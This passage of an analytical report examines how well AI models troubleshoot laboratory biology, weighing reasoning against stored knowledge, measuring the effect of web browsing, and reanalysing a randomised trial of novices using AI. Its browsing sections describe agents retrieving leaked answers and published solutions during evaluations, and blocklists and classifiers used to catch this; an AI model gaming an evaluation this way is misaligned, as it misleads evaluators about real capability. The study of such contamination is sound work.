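One comparison even favours the model that reasons less. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025), a study of how well models write laboratory protocols, GPT-5 averaged 40.5 on one group of tasks, while GPT-5 Chat, a conversational version without long reasoning, averaged 57.2. Most of the nine measures averaged here score similarity to a reference answer, such as shared words and keywords and the same order of steps, so a correct solution in different words or with extra steps would lose points. The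 result suggests that GPT-5 wrote less conventional protocols, but it is poor evidence that reasoning made the model worse at biology.

Step-by-step prompting allows a similar test on models that have no reasoning setting. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Hypothesis-Driven Experiment Planning in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that weaker models could revise their beliefs after seeing results and could tell hypotheses apart, but struggled to design an experiment that would separate one hypothesis from another. Either the models lacked the ability or the prompt had not asked for it clearly enough. To find out which, the researchers wrote a second prompt that spelled out four reasoning steps, and matched 1,078 pairs of reasoning traces by model, reaction system and round of the experiment.

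An evaluator could make the same comparison on troubleshooting questions by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet each VCT question twice, once telling it to answer immediately and once telling it to list the possible causes and test each against the evidence. If the second instruction raised its score close to o3's, much of the improvement between the two models would be due to a kind of reasoning that older models could already do.

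Such a test needs about 400 questions to detect a 5-point effect when scores are near 50% and r is 0.5. SecureBio's three troubleshooting tests together have 401 questions without images, which would be just enough. Using only these questions would also make the result easier to interpret, because longer reasoning does little to help when a model has missed a detail in an image.

### The case for reasoning

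The strongest evidence for reasoning is that models solve problems whose answers they can't have memorised. A model that outscores most PhD scientists on TroubleshootingBench's unpublished protocols has to connect a described failure to a particular step in a procedure it has never seen. In the plate example, too, possible causes of an empty plate are easy to find, and the hard part is using the control to rule out most of them.

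The timing of the gains also fits the reasoning explanation. By SecureBio's measurements, two-thirds of the current lead over experts came with models that reason at length. Of the open-weight models that Meta tested, only one was clearly ahead of the virologists, and it was the only reasoning model with broad training. o4-mini scored above the expert mark on the tacit-knowledge test even though it failed four out of five factual questions on SimpleQA.

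*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of understanding and modifying real laboratory protocols, found in an informal analysis of failures that models do comparatively well at reasoning from experimental evidence to the conclusions it supports. It also found that they do worse when a task requires tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would consider the most likely or best approach, which may explain their weaker results in troubleshooting. If this analysis is right, inference is already the models' strength, and it would be natural to credit the recent gains to it.

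The small difference between GPT-5.5 and Pro is also consistent with this view. Further reasoning would add little once a model has ruled out the impossible causes. The gains from reasoning may therefore have been large between 2024 and 2025 and small since.

### The case for stored knowledge

Models passed the median virologist before developers trained them to reason at length. This is the best argument that knowledge, rather than long reasoning, put them ahead. SecureBio's explanation is that they had absorbed the scattered consensus of many specialists, which would account for their lead without any change in how they reason.

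More recent evidence also suggests that knowledge matters more than computation. Ten times the computation added about 2 points across three tests, while extra training in the life sciences added 9 points on one of them. *BenchBench-Protocol* can also support this view. If models now fail mainly because they lack tacit knowledge, learning more of it would raise their scores.

Newer models seem to know more. When SecureBio compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, the largest improvement was on World Class Bio, where the score rose by about 9 points to 68%. The VCT score rose by only about 2 points. Both models use reasoning, so its introduction can't explain the difference between them, though Sol may also reason better.

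Model size gives weaker support. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, and the largest, Sol, scored highest on the virology questions, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. On the tacit-knowledge test, the smaller Terra led with 84.1%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that after an update that month, the smallest model, Luna, scored 83.0% on this test, ahead of Sol. The test has only 60 questions and counts refusals as correct, so these results can't show that the small models know as much as the large one. But larger models may reason better as well as know more, so Sol's higher scores on the other tests can't be attributed to knowledge alone.

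TroubleshootingBench is weaker evidence against this view than it seems. Its protocols are unpublished, but people have written a great deal about what happens when someone breaks up a sample badly or leaves out a washing step. A model that knows the usual consequences of common mistakes needs only a short inference to apply that knowledge to a new procedure.

On balance, knowledge better explains how models first reached expert level. The later rise is harder to explain. The comparison between gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick suggests that training a model to reason helps considerably, while the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Pro suggests that adding still more computation helps little, and these could both be true.

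### Questions that need both

Part of the difficulty is that most troubleshooting questions require knowledge and reasoning together. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it knows the relevant cause, with probability K, and then picks that cause over the others, with probability R. Its expected score is K × R. Invented values can reproduce the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Astra in two ways:

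| | Knowledge (K) | Reasoning (R) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, version A | 0.60 | 0.56 | 33.6% |
| Newer model, version A | 0.75 | 0.77 | 57.8% |
| Older model, version B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 33.6% |
| Newer model, version B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 57.8% |

Reasoning improved more than knowledge in version A and less in version B. The scores are identical, so it is impossible to determine which version is true from total scores.

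Evaluators could measure K separately by asking a model to list every plausible cause of a failure and checking whether the list includes the right one. They could also give the model a list of causes that includes the right one, with a sentence on how each works, and see whether it chooses correctly. If an older model does nearly as well as a newer one with that help, the newer model's advantage is mostly knowledge. If the gap remains, the newer model is better at using the evidence.

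## The same model with and without web browsing

A model that doesn't know why an experiment failed may be able to look it up. Browsing should mainly raise K in the last table, the probability that the model knows the relevant cause. If models fail because they lack facts that are on the web, turning browsing on should raise their scores a lot.

Browsing added 0 to 7 points in the troubleshooting tests where OpenAI has quantified its effect. None of these gains is clearly larger than chance could produce.

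### Deep research with browsing on and off

The fullest early comparison is in OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Deep research is an agent that runs on an early version of o3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to search, read pages and decide what to look for next, then ran it on four biology tests with and without browsing.

| | Questions | With browsing | Without | Difference | Standard error if r = 0 | Standard error if r = 0.5 |
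|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | 108 | 28% | 27% | +1 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| BioLP-bench | 800 | not stated | not stated | +2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | probably 72% | probably 68% | +4 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| WMDP biology | 1,520 | 90% | 87% | +3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

As before, r is the question-by-question correlation between the two runs. The BioLP-bench row assumes scores near 50%, where the standard error is largest. The tacit-knowledge row assumes the test already had 60 questions, as later versions did.

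On ProtocolQA, one percentage point is about one question. With r = 0.5, the 95% interval for the effect of browsing runs from about −7 to 9 points, so the result is consistent with browsing helping moderately or not at all.

The direction of the tacit-knowledge result is ambiguous. OpenAI writes that deep research "with and without browsing" scored "68% and 72%", which in that order would mean that browsing lowered the score by 4 points. A few sentences later, it reports a 4% uplift from browsing. The second statement gives the direction explicitly, so 72% is probably the score with browsing. Either way, the difference is small, at two or three questions out of 60.

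BioLP-bench's 800 questions come from only 11 protocols, so its results are less precise than they look. If the effects of browsing on questions about the same protocol had a correlation of just 0.05, the standard error would roughly double, to nearly 4 points. OpenAI gives an expert baseline of 38.4% for this test, and its models from o3-mini onwards all exceeded it. Planted errors therefore don't favour people on every test, which weakens one explanation for the models' poor results on ProtocolQA. Oddly, Meta later measured only 25% for gpt-oss-120b, a newer reasoning model, possibly because the two companies graded the answers differently.

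WMDP, a published multiple-choice quiz on hazardous knowledge, is the only test where the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Browsing cut the share of wrong answers from 13% to 10%. But the quiz tests knowledge, and a model can do well on it without being able to troubleshoot.

Poor search skills are unlikely to explain the small gains. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, o3 scored 49% from memory. With browsing, it scored 95.4%, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Somebody has usually published the answer to such a question. In the plate example, by contrast, a leading model probably already knows the possible causes that a search would quickly find, and no web page shows what the student wrote on her lids.

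### The virology questions and the missing run

OpenAI says browsing improved deep research's performance on SecureBio's 350 virology questions, which OpenAI ran in the single-select format. With browsing, the released version scored 55%. A research version without the final safety training scored 62%, 21 points above GPT-4o. OpenAI says the model must have found useful information rather than the answers, because nobody has published the questions.

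That is plausible, but the text of the card gives no score for either version with browsing off. The 21-point lead over GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of browsing, because GPT-4o is an older model without reasoning training, and the lead also reflects long reasoning and whatever else OpenAI improved in between. The lead shrinks to 14 points if the released model is used instead of the research one.

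Testing the research version once more with browsing off would have helped show how much browsing contributed. If it had scored 58%, browsing would account for 4 of the 21 points, and the newer model with its longer reasoning for the other 17. If it had scored 50%, browsing would account for 12. Even this test would only measure what browsing adds to a model trained to browse, and GPT-4o might have gained less from the same tool.

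The OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites the company's past work for the claim that browsing "substantially improves" results on biology risk tests. Those tests may include the virology questions. The four comparisons in the table do not support so strong a claim for troubleshooting.

### When the web contains the answers

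A model with browsing can also score higher because of contamination, meaning that it finds the answers online. The deep research card describes an example from computer security. OpenAI tested the model on public hacking challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. People often post their solutions to these challenges. OpenAI found many runs in which the model had come across crucial steps or the hidden string itself, and recalculated the success rates without those runs.

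| Level of challenge | Success rate with browsing | After removing contaminated runs | Minimum share of contaminated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% | 9% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% | 14% |

The last column is a rough calculation, (all runs − clean runs) / (1 − clean runs), with the rates as fractions. It assumes that every contaminated run succeeded. If some failed, the true share was higher.

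After excluding contaminated runs, OpenAI found no significant difference between the model's performance with and without browsing. With those runs included, the model solved 70% of the professional challenges with browsing and 47% without, given 12 attempts at each.

The corrected rates are also inexact. A model may search for a published solution mostly when it is stuck, in which case the remaining runs would be the easier ones. Or the best-known challenges, which have the most solutions online, may be the easy ones, and removing them would have the opposite effect. It is also hard to define contamination. A model can find part of a solution without searching for it, or search for a solution and find only one to a different challenge, which OpenAI does not count as contamination.

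In biology, the virology and tacit-knowledge questions are unpublished, but BioLP-bench and WMDP are public, and OpenAI adapted ProtocolQA from a public test. OpenAI takes the small differences between scores with and without browsing on these three as a sign that the model was not finding hints or solutions. This is reasonable, as long as browsing doesn't also lead the model to wrong answers. A model that looked up three answers but was misled by bad pages on two other questions would show a net gain of only one correct answer.

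### Blocklists and reviewed runs

In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported that a version of o3 trained not to refuse scored 43% on ProtocolQA with browsing, above the median scientist's 42%. That lead was about one question out of 108. In July, OpenAI published a lower score for the same model after "further decontamination efforts", and every model was again below the median scientist.

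By August, OpenAI had a fixed procedure for both ProtocolQA and the virology questions, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A blocklist removes certain websites from the search results. A classifier then checks the records of each run for possible cheating, and people review every run it flags.

According to Wallace and colleagues, one of the sites blocked for ProtocolQA is protocols.io, where researchers share their methods. A model that found the original protocol there could compare it line by line with the faulty version, which would defeat the purpose of the test. But a sensible researcher in a real laboratory would make that comparison as one of the first steps. The block therefore helps ProtocolQA test what a model can work out for itself, but makes it a worse test of how much browsing would help someone in the laboratory.

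The review of flagged runs has a different weakness. People who look only at flagged runs can correct false alarms, but they never see the cases the classifier missed. For example, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, built a detector for leaked answers and checked it against human labels on a medical test. Everything the detector flagged was a real leak, but it missed about one in six leaks.

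OpenAI went further to prevent cheating on its hacking challenges when it trained a version of gpt-oss to browse. Wallace and colleagues had o3 search for every site with solutions and blocked them all, along with any page that contained the hidden string and most pages that named the challenge. They saw no cheating after that, but the model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs and found something helpful by browsing in only 4%.

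Figures like these are more informative than a difference between two scores. If browsing helps in 4% of runs, it can't raise the success rate by more than 4 points. With the same count for troubleshooting questions, researchers could tell whether models rarely search, search and find nothing, or find the right page and still get the answer wrong.

### What the VCT's design implies

SecureBio filtered out questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which removed many of the questions on which browsing would have helped most. For example, a web search may greatly help a student who asks which antibiotic goes with a common plasmid, but the filter would have removed that sort of question. A small effect of browsing on the VCT would therefore be weak evidence that browsing is useless in everyday laboratory work.

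The virologists who set the expert baseline could use the web, so a lack of web access doesn't explain their low score. Reflection AI tested open-weight models without any tools, and the best of them still scored more than twice as high as the experts, who could browse. Browsing can't have produced that lead, although the models had presumably learned from much of the same web in training.

SecureBio also tested whether a stronger browsing agent could answer VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong. According to OpenAI, SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with a visual browser, 15 questions that o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs. The agent answered none of them correctly, although at least one human expert had answered each one correctly.

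The agent did better on ten World Class Bio questions that SecureBio chose because they depended on finding particular publications. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. These samples are tiny, and a score of zero out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%. The two systems also differ in ways other than browsing. Even so, the results fit the idea that search helps with questions about the literature and does little for difficult troubleshooting.

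SecureBio also tested the agent on some MBCT and HPCT questions, but by then the agent had apparently changed. It answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search and did worse than o3, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of browsing.

### Do models that search better gain more?

OpenAI reported that browsing raised o3's score on the tacit-knowledge test by 7 points but did not raise the score of the smaller o4-mini. Because o4-mini knew far fewer facts, it should have gained more if browsing simply filled gaps in knowledge. It may have gained less because a model has to know a field fairly well to choose the right search terms and recognise a relevant page. But the difference between the two gains could be chance, since 7 points is about four questions and the standard error of the difference is about 8 points.

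The gpt-oss models show the opposite pattern on general science tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tools raised the larger model's score from 14.9% to 19.0% and the smaller one's from 10.9% to 17.3% at high reasoning effort. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test designed to be "Google-proof", the larger model gained 0.8 points and the smaller one 2.7. The tools included a Python environment as well as a browser, so OpenAI's figures give only an approximate upper limit on what browsing added.

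Reasoning may affect how much tools help a model. On Humanity's Last Exam, tools added 1.8 points to the smaller model's score at medium reasoning effort and 6.4 at high effort. The larger model's gains were less regular, at 3.9 points for low effort, 2.7 for medium and 4.1 for high.

The largest recent comparison, by Wang and colleagues, uses medical questions rather than laboratory ones. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six tests with web search on and off, and recorded how often it retrieved a page containing the answer to the test question.

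| | Without search | With search | Gain | Share of errors removed | Questions with leaked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 14.9 points | 54% | 24% |
| MMLU, medical | 92.0% | 94.9% | 2.9 points | 36% | 8% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.3 points | 21% | 3% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12.2 points | 17% | 1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 points | 11% | 2% |
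| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0 points | 11% | 3% |

Search removed the largest share of errors on the two tests with the most leaked answers, as we would expect from contamination. But it also helped on MedXpertQA, where the agent found leaked answers to only 23 of 2,450 questions, so leakage can explain at most about 1 point of the 12-point gain. That gain is the best evidence that browsing can add a lot on expert-level questions, though the agent's underlying model was fairly small and may have had more to look up than o3 did. Web search added far less in EPRI's tests on electric power.

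A model that searches better will also find more leaked answers. Tongyi DeepResearch found them for about 3% of the MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions that Wang and colleagues sampled. So if browsing raises scores on a public test by more than it used to, models may be getting better at research or just at finding leaked answers.

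Unpublished questions avoid this problem. A test could run one model with and without browsing on OpenAI's 350 virology questions and the 156 in TroubleshootingBench. If r were 0.5 and the questions were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of 5 points but not one of 2.

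## Trials with novices and what their conversations with AI show

Most of the scores so far come from models that answered prepared questions on their own. At the bench, a person has to notice a problem, describe it to the model, judge the reply and carry out the advice by hand. A model that can answer correctly may be of little use to someone who can't do these things.

A randomised trial can measure how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The organisers decide at random who may use AI, so the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. Earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025.

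### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums. The AI group could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous biology.

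Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI and then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants received goals but no protocols, so they had to find a method and pick the materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The five tasks were to measure small volumes with a pipette, keep human cells alive and dividing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into two plasmids (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and measure the amount of an RNA. The main outcome was success at all three of cell culture, cloning and virus production, which only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group achieved.

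| | AI group | Internet group | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | +4.2 | −8.6 to 16.9 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | +13.6 | −1.8 to 28.1 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 | −14.9 to 9.2 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | +6.3 | −5.2 to 17.8 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | +3.8 | −5.6 to 13.4 |

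Every interval includes zero, but the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

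Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies novices' success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have lowered their success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Of the tasks, cell culture is the one AI is most likely to have helped with. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average, with a 95% interval of one to eleven days. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group. However, this was one of several tasks, and if AI had no effect on any of the last four tasks and their results were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least one would show a gain as strong as the one in the table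 (1 − 0.941⁴ ≈ 0.22).

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than a lead in 21 of 22 independent comparisons would be, because the steps belong to only four tasks. Anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the early ones, so an early lead tends to carry through.

### Photographs, videos and hours of conversation

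About 60% of the AI group sent images to OpenAI's or Google's models. Hong and colleagues did not count uploads to Claude, because its records did not include files. Claude produced about a quarter of the text that participants received, so some of the other 40% may have sent it images.

People who sent more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Each additional standard deviation in the number of images sent was associated with 0.95 times the odds of success, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. This interval is compatible with images helping a fair amount, having no effect or hindering.

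Participants also chose for themselves whether to send photographs. A person whose cells are dying has more reason to photograph them than one whose cells are thriving, and this could hide a real benefit of sending images. The same problem affects the finding that heavier use of AI did not clearly predict success. METR (2026), an AI evaluator whose staff include one of the trial's authors, suspects that many participants were slow to learn to use the models well, and says more data is needed to know whether sending images helps.

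An image-removal test with human participants would provide such data. Half of the participants given AI could use an interface that accepts photographs, and the other half could use the same models without image uploads. The two halves would then differ only in whether they could show the model photographs of the bench.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because participants who favored it may have split their votes among several models. Still, Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how healthy cells look, better than a written exchange does. The novices needed to see an expert at work, and a model that reads photographs perfectly would not meet that need unless it could also show people what to do.

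### Recounting the cloning task

Molecular cloning was the only one of the five tasks at which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. Participants first had to work out, at a computer, which of 17 pieces of DNA would fit together into each plasmid and by what method. Then they joined the pieces at the bench.

In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the right ones. Twelve of the 56 (21%) made both plasmids. On these figures, nearly everyone who started had a workable plan, but most of them failed in the lab work.

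*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that changes how these results should be interpreted. It found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. A participant who could not decide and ordered a large part of the bank would have counted as correct.

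The researchers therefore used the participants' laboratory notebooks to record which pieces each person had combined in the last attempt. They found that 27 people had used the wrong pieces, including the four whom the original analysis had counted. Of the 33 who had used the right pieces, four had used the wrong method, which left 29 whose plan could have worked.

| Where the 77 people in the AI group ended up | Number |
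|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however well they carried it out. Excluding them, the success rate at the bench is 12/29, or 41%, about twice the original figure.

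The transcripts help explain why so many plans were wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had also seen models propose wrong sequences and reagents. They found that the AI group placed its first order sooner than the internet group but did not get the order right more often.

Better image perception would not have prevented these mistakes, because the choice depends on DNA sequences, which are text. Browsing would probably have helped little, since a web page can explain a method for joining DNA but is unlikely to list which of this trial's 17 pieces fit together. The model had to know how the methods work and apply that knowledge to the sequences. The participants may be partly to blame, because a model can choose correctly only if someone gives it all the sequences and describes the intended plasmid.

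### How far to trust the 41%

The 31 people with unworkable plans might also have failed at the bench. The participants who spotted bad advice may also have been more careful with a pipette. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell, and say that bench success "could be as high as" 41%.

As a rough estimate, if those 31 had received the right plan and then succeeded 41% of the time, there would have been about 13 more successes, for a total of 25 out of 77, or 32%. If they had been half as likely to succeed as the others, the total would have been about 18, or 23%. If none of them could have managed the bench work, the total would have stayed at 12.

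Counting only the last attempt may also raise the figure, because participants could try as often as they liked. Someone who had the right pieces, failed because of clumsy bench work and then tried different pieces would count as having chosen wrongly and be left out of the group of 29. All 12 successful participants remain in the group because they had no reason to change a plan that worked. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for 12 out of 29 runs from about 23% to 59%.

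To explain why the AI group did no better than the internet group, researchers would also need the same recount for the internet group, where 14 of 76 people succeeded. If those participants chose the wrong pieces just as often, AI advice was no worse than what people worked out for themselves. If they did so less often, bad advice may have cancelled out any help the models gave elsewhere in the task.

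Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 give better advice than those from 2025. The newer models avoid several of the earlier ones' consequential mistakes, recommend the right pieces and method, and handle poorly written prompts much better.

The second improvement may matter as much as the first, since novices often don't know which details to mention. The student with the empty plate, for example, did not say which antibiotic was in the jelly. A model that asks about the antibiotic is more useful to her than one that needs a complete description to reason correctly. These results concern the quality of the advice, though, and we would need a new trial to find out whether more people succeed with it.

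### Novices with AI on written tests

If a lack of manual skill were novices' only obstacle, novices with AI should do about as well as the model alone on tasks that need no bench work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the VCT.

Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks, each working either with AI or without it. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

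Across the tasks in this study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, novices with AI scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for expert virologists. They also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert baseline. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time.

These results are striking for people with no biology training, but the written test results come from only ten people. Some participants had also worked in evaluating AI models, so they may have been better at questioning a model than most novices.

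The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI help. On the full VCT, o3 alone scored 43.8%. The set-ups differed, so the comparison is rough, but a novice who had copied o3's answers would probably have scored well above 27.7%.

All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the loss. If each question has seven statements, as assumed earlier, a score of 27.7% means that novices judged about 83% of statements correctly, compared with 89% for o3, a difference of roughly 0.4 statements per question. A novice who followed o3 but wrongly overruled it on one statement in two out of every five questions would lose about that much.

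### What is lost between the model and the user

Part of the loss occurs when people choose which answer to trust. Participants in both studies could consult several models, which sometimes disagree. A virologist can often tell which answer makes sense, but a novice may choose the answer that sounds more confident or stick with a guess they made before asking. Hong and colleagues argue that novices may not recognise an incomplete answer or know what to ask next.

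Experience with bad advice may also make people less willing to follow good advice. Between the second and eighth weeks of Active Site's trial, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. Some distrust was reasonable, given the models' poor advice about cloning.

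The written tests probably understate how much relevant information novices leave out when they ask an AI for help in the laboratory. An expert has already put the relevant facts into each VCT question, and a novice can paste the whole text into a chat window. In the laboratory, the novice has to decide what is relevant. If she doesn't realise that the lids matter, she won't mention or photograph them.

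One way to think about this is as a chain of four conditions, all of which must hold:

chance of success = D × M × J × H

Here D is the probability that the person describes the problem well enough, M that the model then gives the right answer, J that the person recognises and follows it, and H that the person carries it out correctly. With invented values of 0.7 for D, 0.8 for M, 0.8 for J and 0.6 for H, the chance of success is their product, about 27%.

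If a better model raises M to 0.95, the total rises only to about 32%. The gain would be 15 points in a test of the model alone but 5 points in a trial with novices. If the better model also handles vague descriptions, so that D rises to 0.9, the total reaches about 41%. The finding about poorly written prompts could therefore matter a lot in a new trial.

### Unskilled hands or weak models?

Some people have concluded from Active Site's trial that written advice can't replace hands-on skill, so AI will do little for novices even as it improves. Others have concluded that mid-2025 models weren't good enough.

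The recount of the cloning task supports the first conclusion, because 17 of the 29 people whose plan could have worked still did not finish. If everyone in the AI group had started with a perfect plan and finished at the same 41% rate, most would still have failed within the eight weeks. However, some of those 17 people may have failed for reasons other than manual skill. Bench work involves many small decisions about amounts, timing and what to do after a bad result, and a better model could have advised on those.

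The cell culture results, however, suggest that unskilled hands were not the main barrier. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because scientists usually learn sterile technique, and how to judge cells by eye, from a mentor. Yet 55% of the novices managed it with the internet alone, and AI appeared to help most on this task. If unskilled hands were the main barrier, AI should have helped least with a task like this one and most with choosing DNA pieces on a screen. The trial found nearly the opposite, although the intervals are wide enough that the pattern could be due to chance.

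Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, also doubt that inexperience is much of an obstacle. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), they warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on it as a safeguard. They focus on basic laboratory skills, where the trial partly supports them, since most participants learned to pipette accurately and keep cells alive. The trial supports them less on cloning and virus production, where more than four in five participants in each group failed.

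Findings about AI go out of date quickly, which gives the second conclusion some support. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classed 44% of the claims as expired, because the effect had largely disappeared in newer models, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired claims were about mistakes that newer models no longer make, and the bad cloning advice seems to be the same kind of mistake.

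But those studies tested models working alone. Newer models do not improve people's manual skill, and they may or may not make people better at judging advice. In the formula, M has probably risen a lot since 2025 and D somewhat, but nobody has shown that J or H has changed.

For the cloning task, weak advice explains the failures better than the original analysis suggested. It accounts for up to 31 of the 65 people who did not succeed, and difficulty with bench work accounts for up to 17. The remaining 17 never requested materials, and weak advice, difficulty with bench work or loss of interest could have stopped them. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what current models would add, but it is a good reason not to expect novices' results to improve as much as models' test scores have.

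### Guidance from a camera

A photograph of a result doesn't show the movements that led to it, where many mistakes happen. No picture of the final readings would have revealed the mistake of the researcher who sucked up cells while washing them, but someone watching the pipette might have noticed it at once.

Developers have begun to build AI systems that watch experiments. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes one called LabOS, which combines smart goggles with an AI model that guides the wearer during the experiment. The system records the whole experiment, so it can review small details to find the step that went wrong. It can also have a robotic arm do tedious jobs such as mixing.

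Live guidance of this kind could raise several terms of the formula at once. The novice would no longer have to decide what to describe, and the system could correct a movement before it ruined the sample. But it would also depend far more on image perception than a chat window does. Current models often misread still photographs, so they might also misread a gloved hand in motion and interrupt someone who was doing the job correctly.

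If novices do better with the goggles, the camera may not be the reason, because goggles that only read out the next step at the right moment might help just as much. A trial could test this by giving one group the full system and another the same goggles and instructions with the camera feed switched off. It would need about 160 people in each group, twice as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 55% to 70%.

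Researchers could start with the easier question of whether models can interpret ordinary laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built the set because other tests rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Novices' photographs are likely to be ambiguous too, so a model's score on published figures may overstate how well it would read them.

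New trials with people are slow by comparison. According to METR, developers released four leading models while Active Site's trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year, and Active Site plans to repeat its trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies could find greater uplift.

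METR says that most of a trial's cost is fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place. A repeat trial could therefore include one group using the 2025 models and another using current models. If both groups worked in the same laboratory on the same tasks, the difference in their results would show how much of the improvement in test scores carries over to laboratory work.
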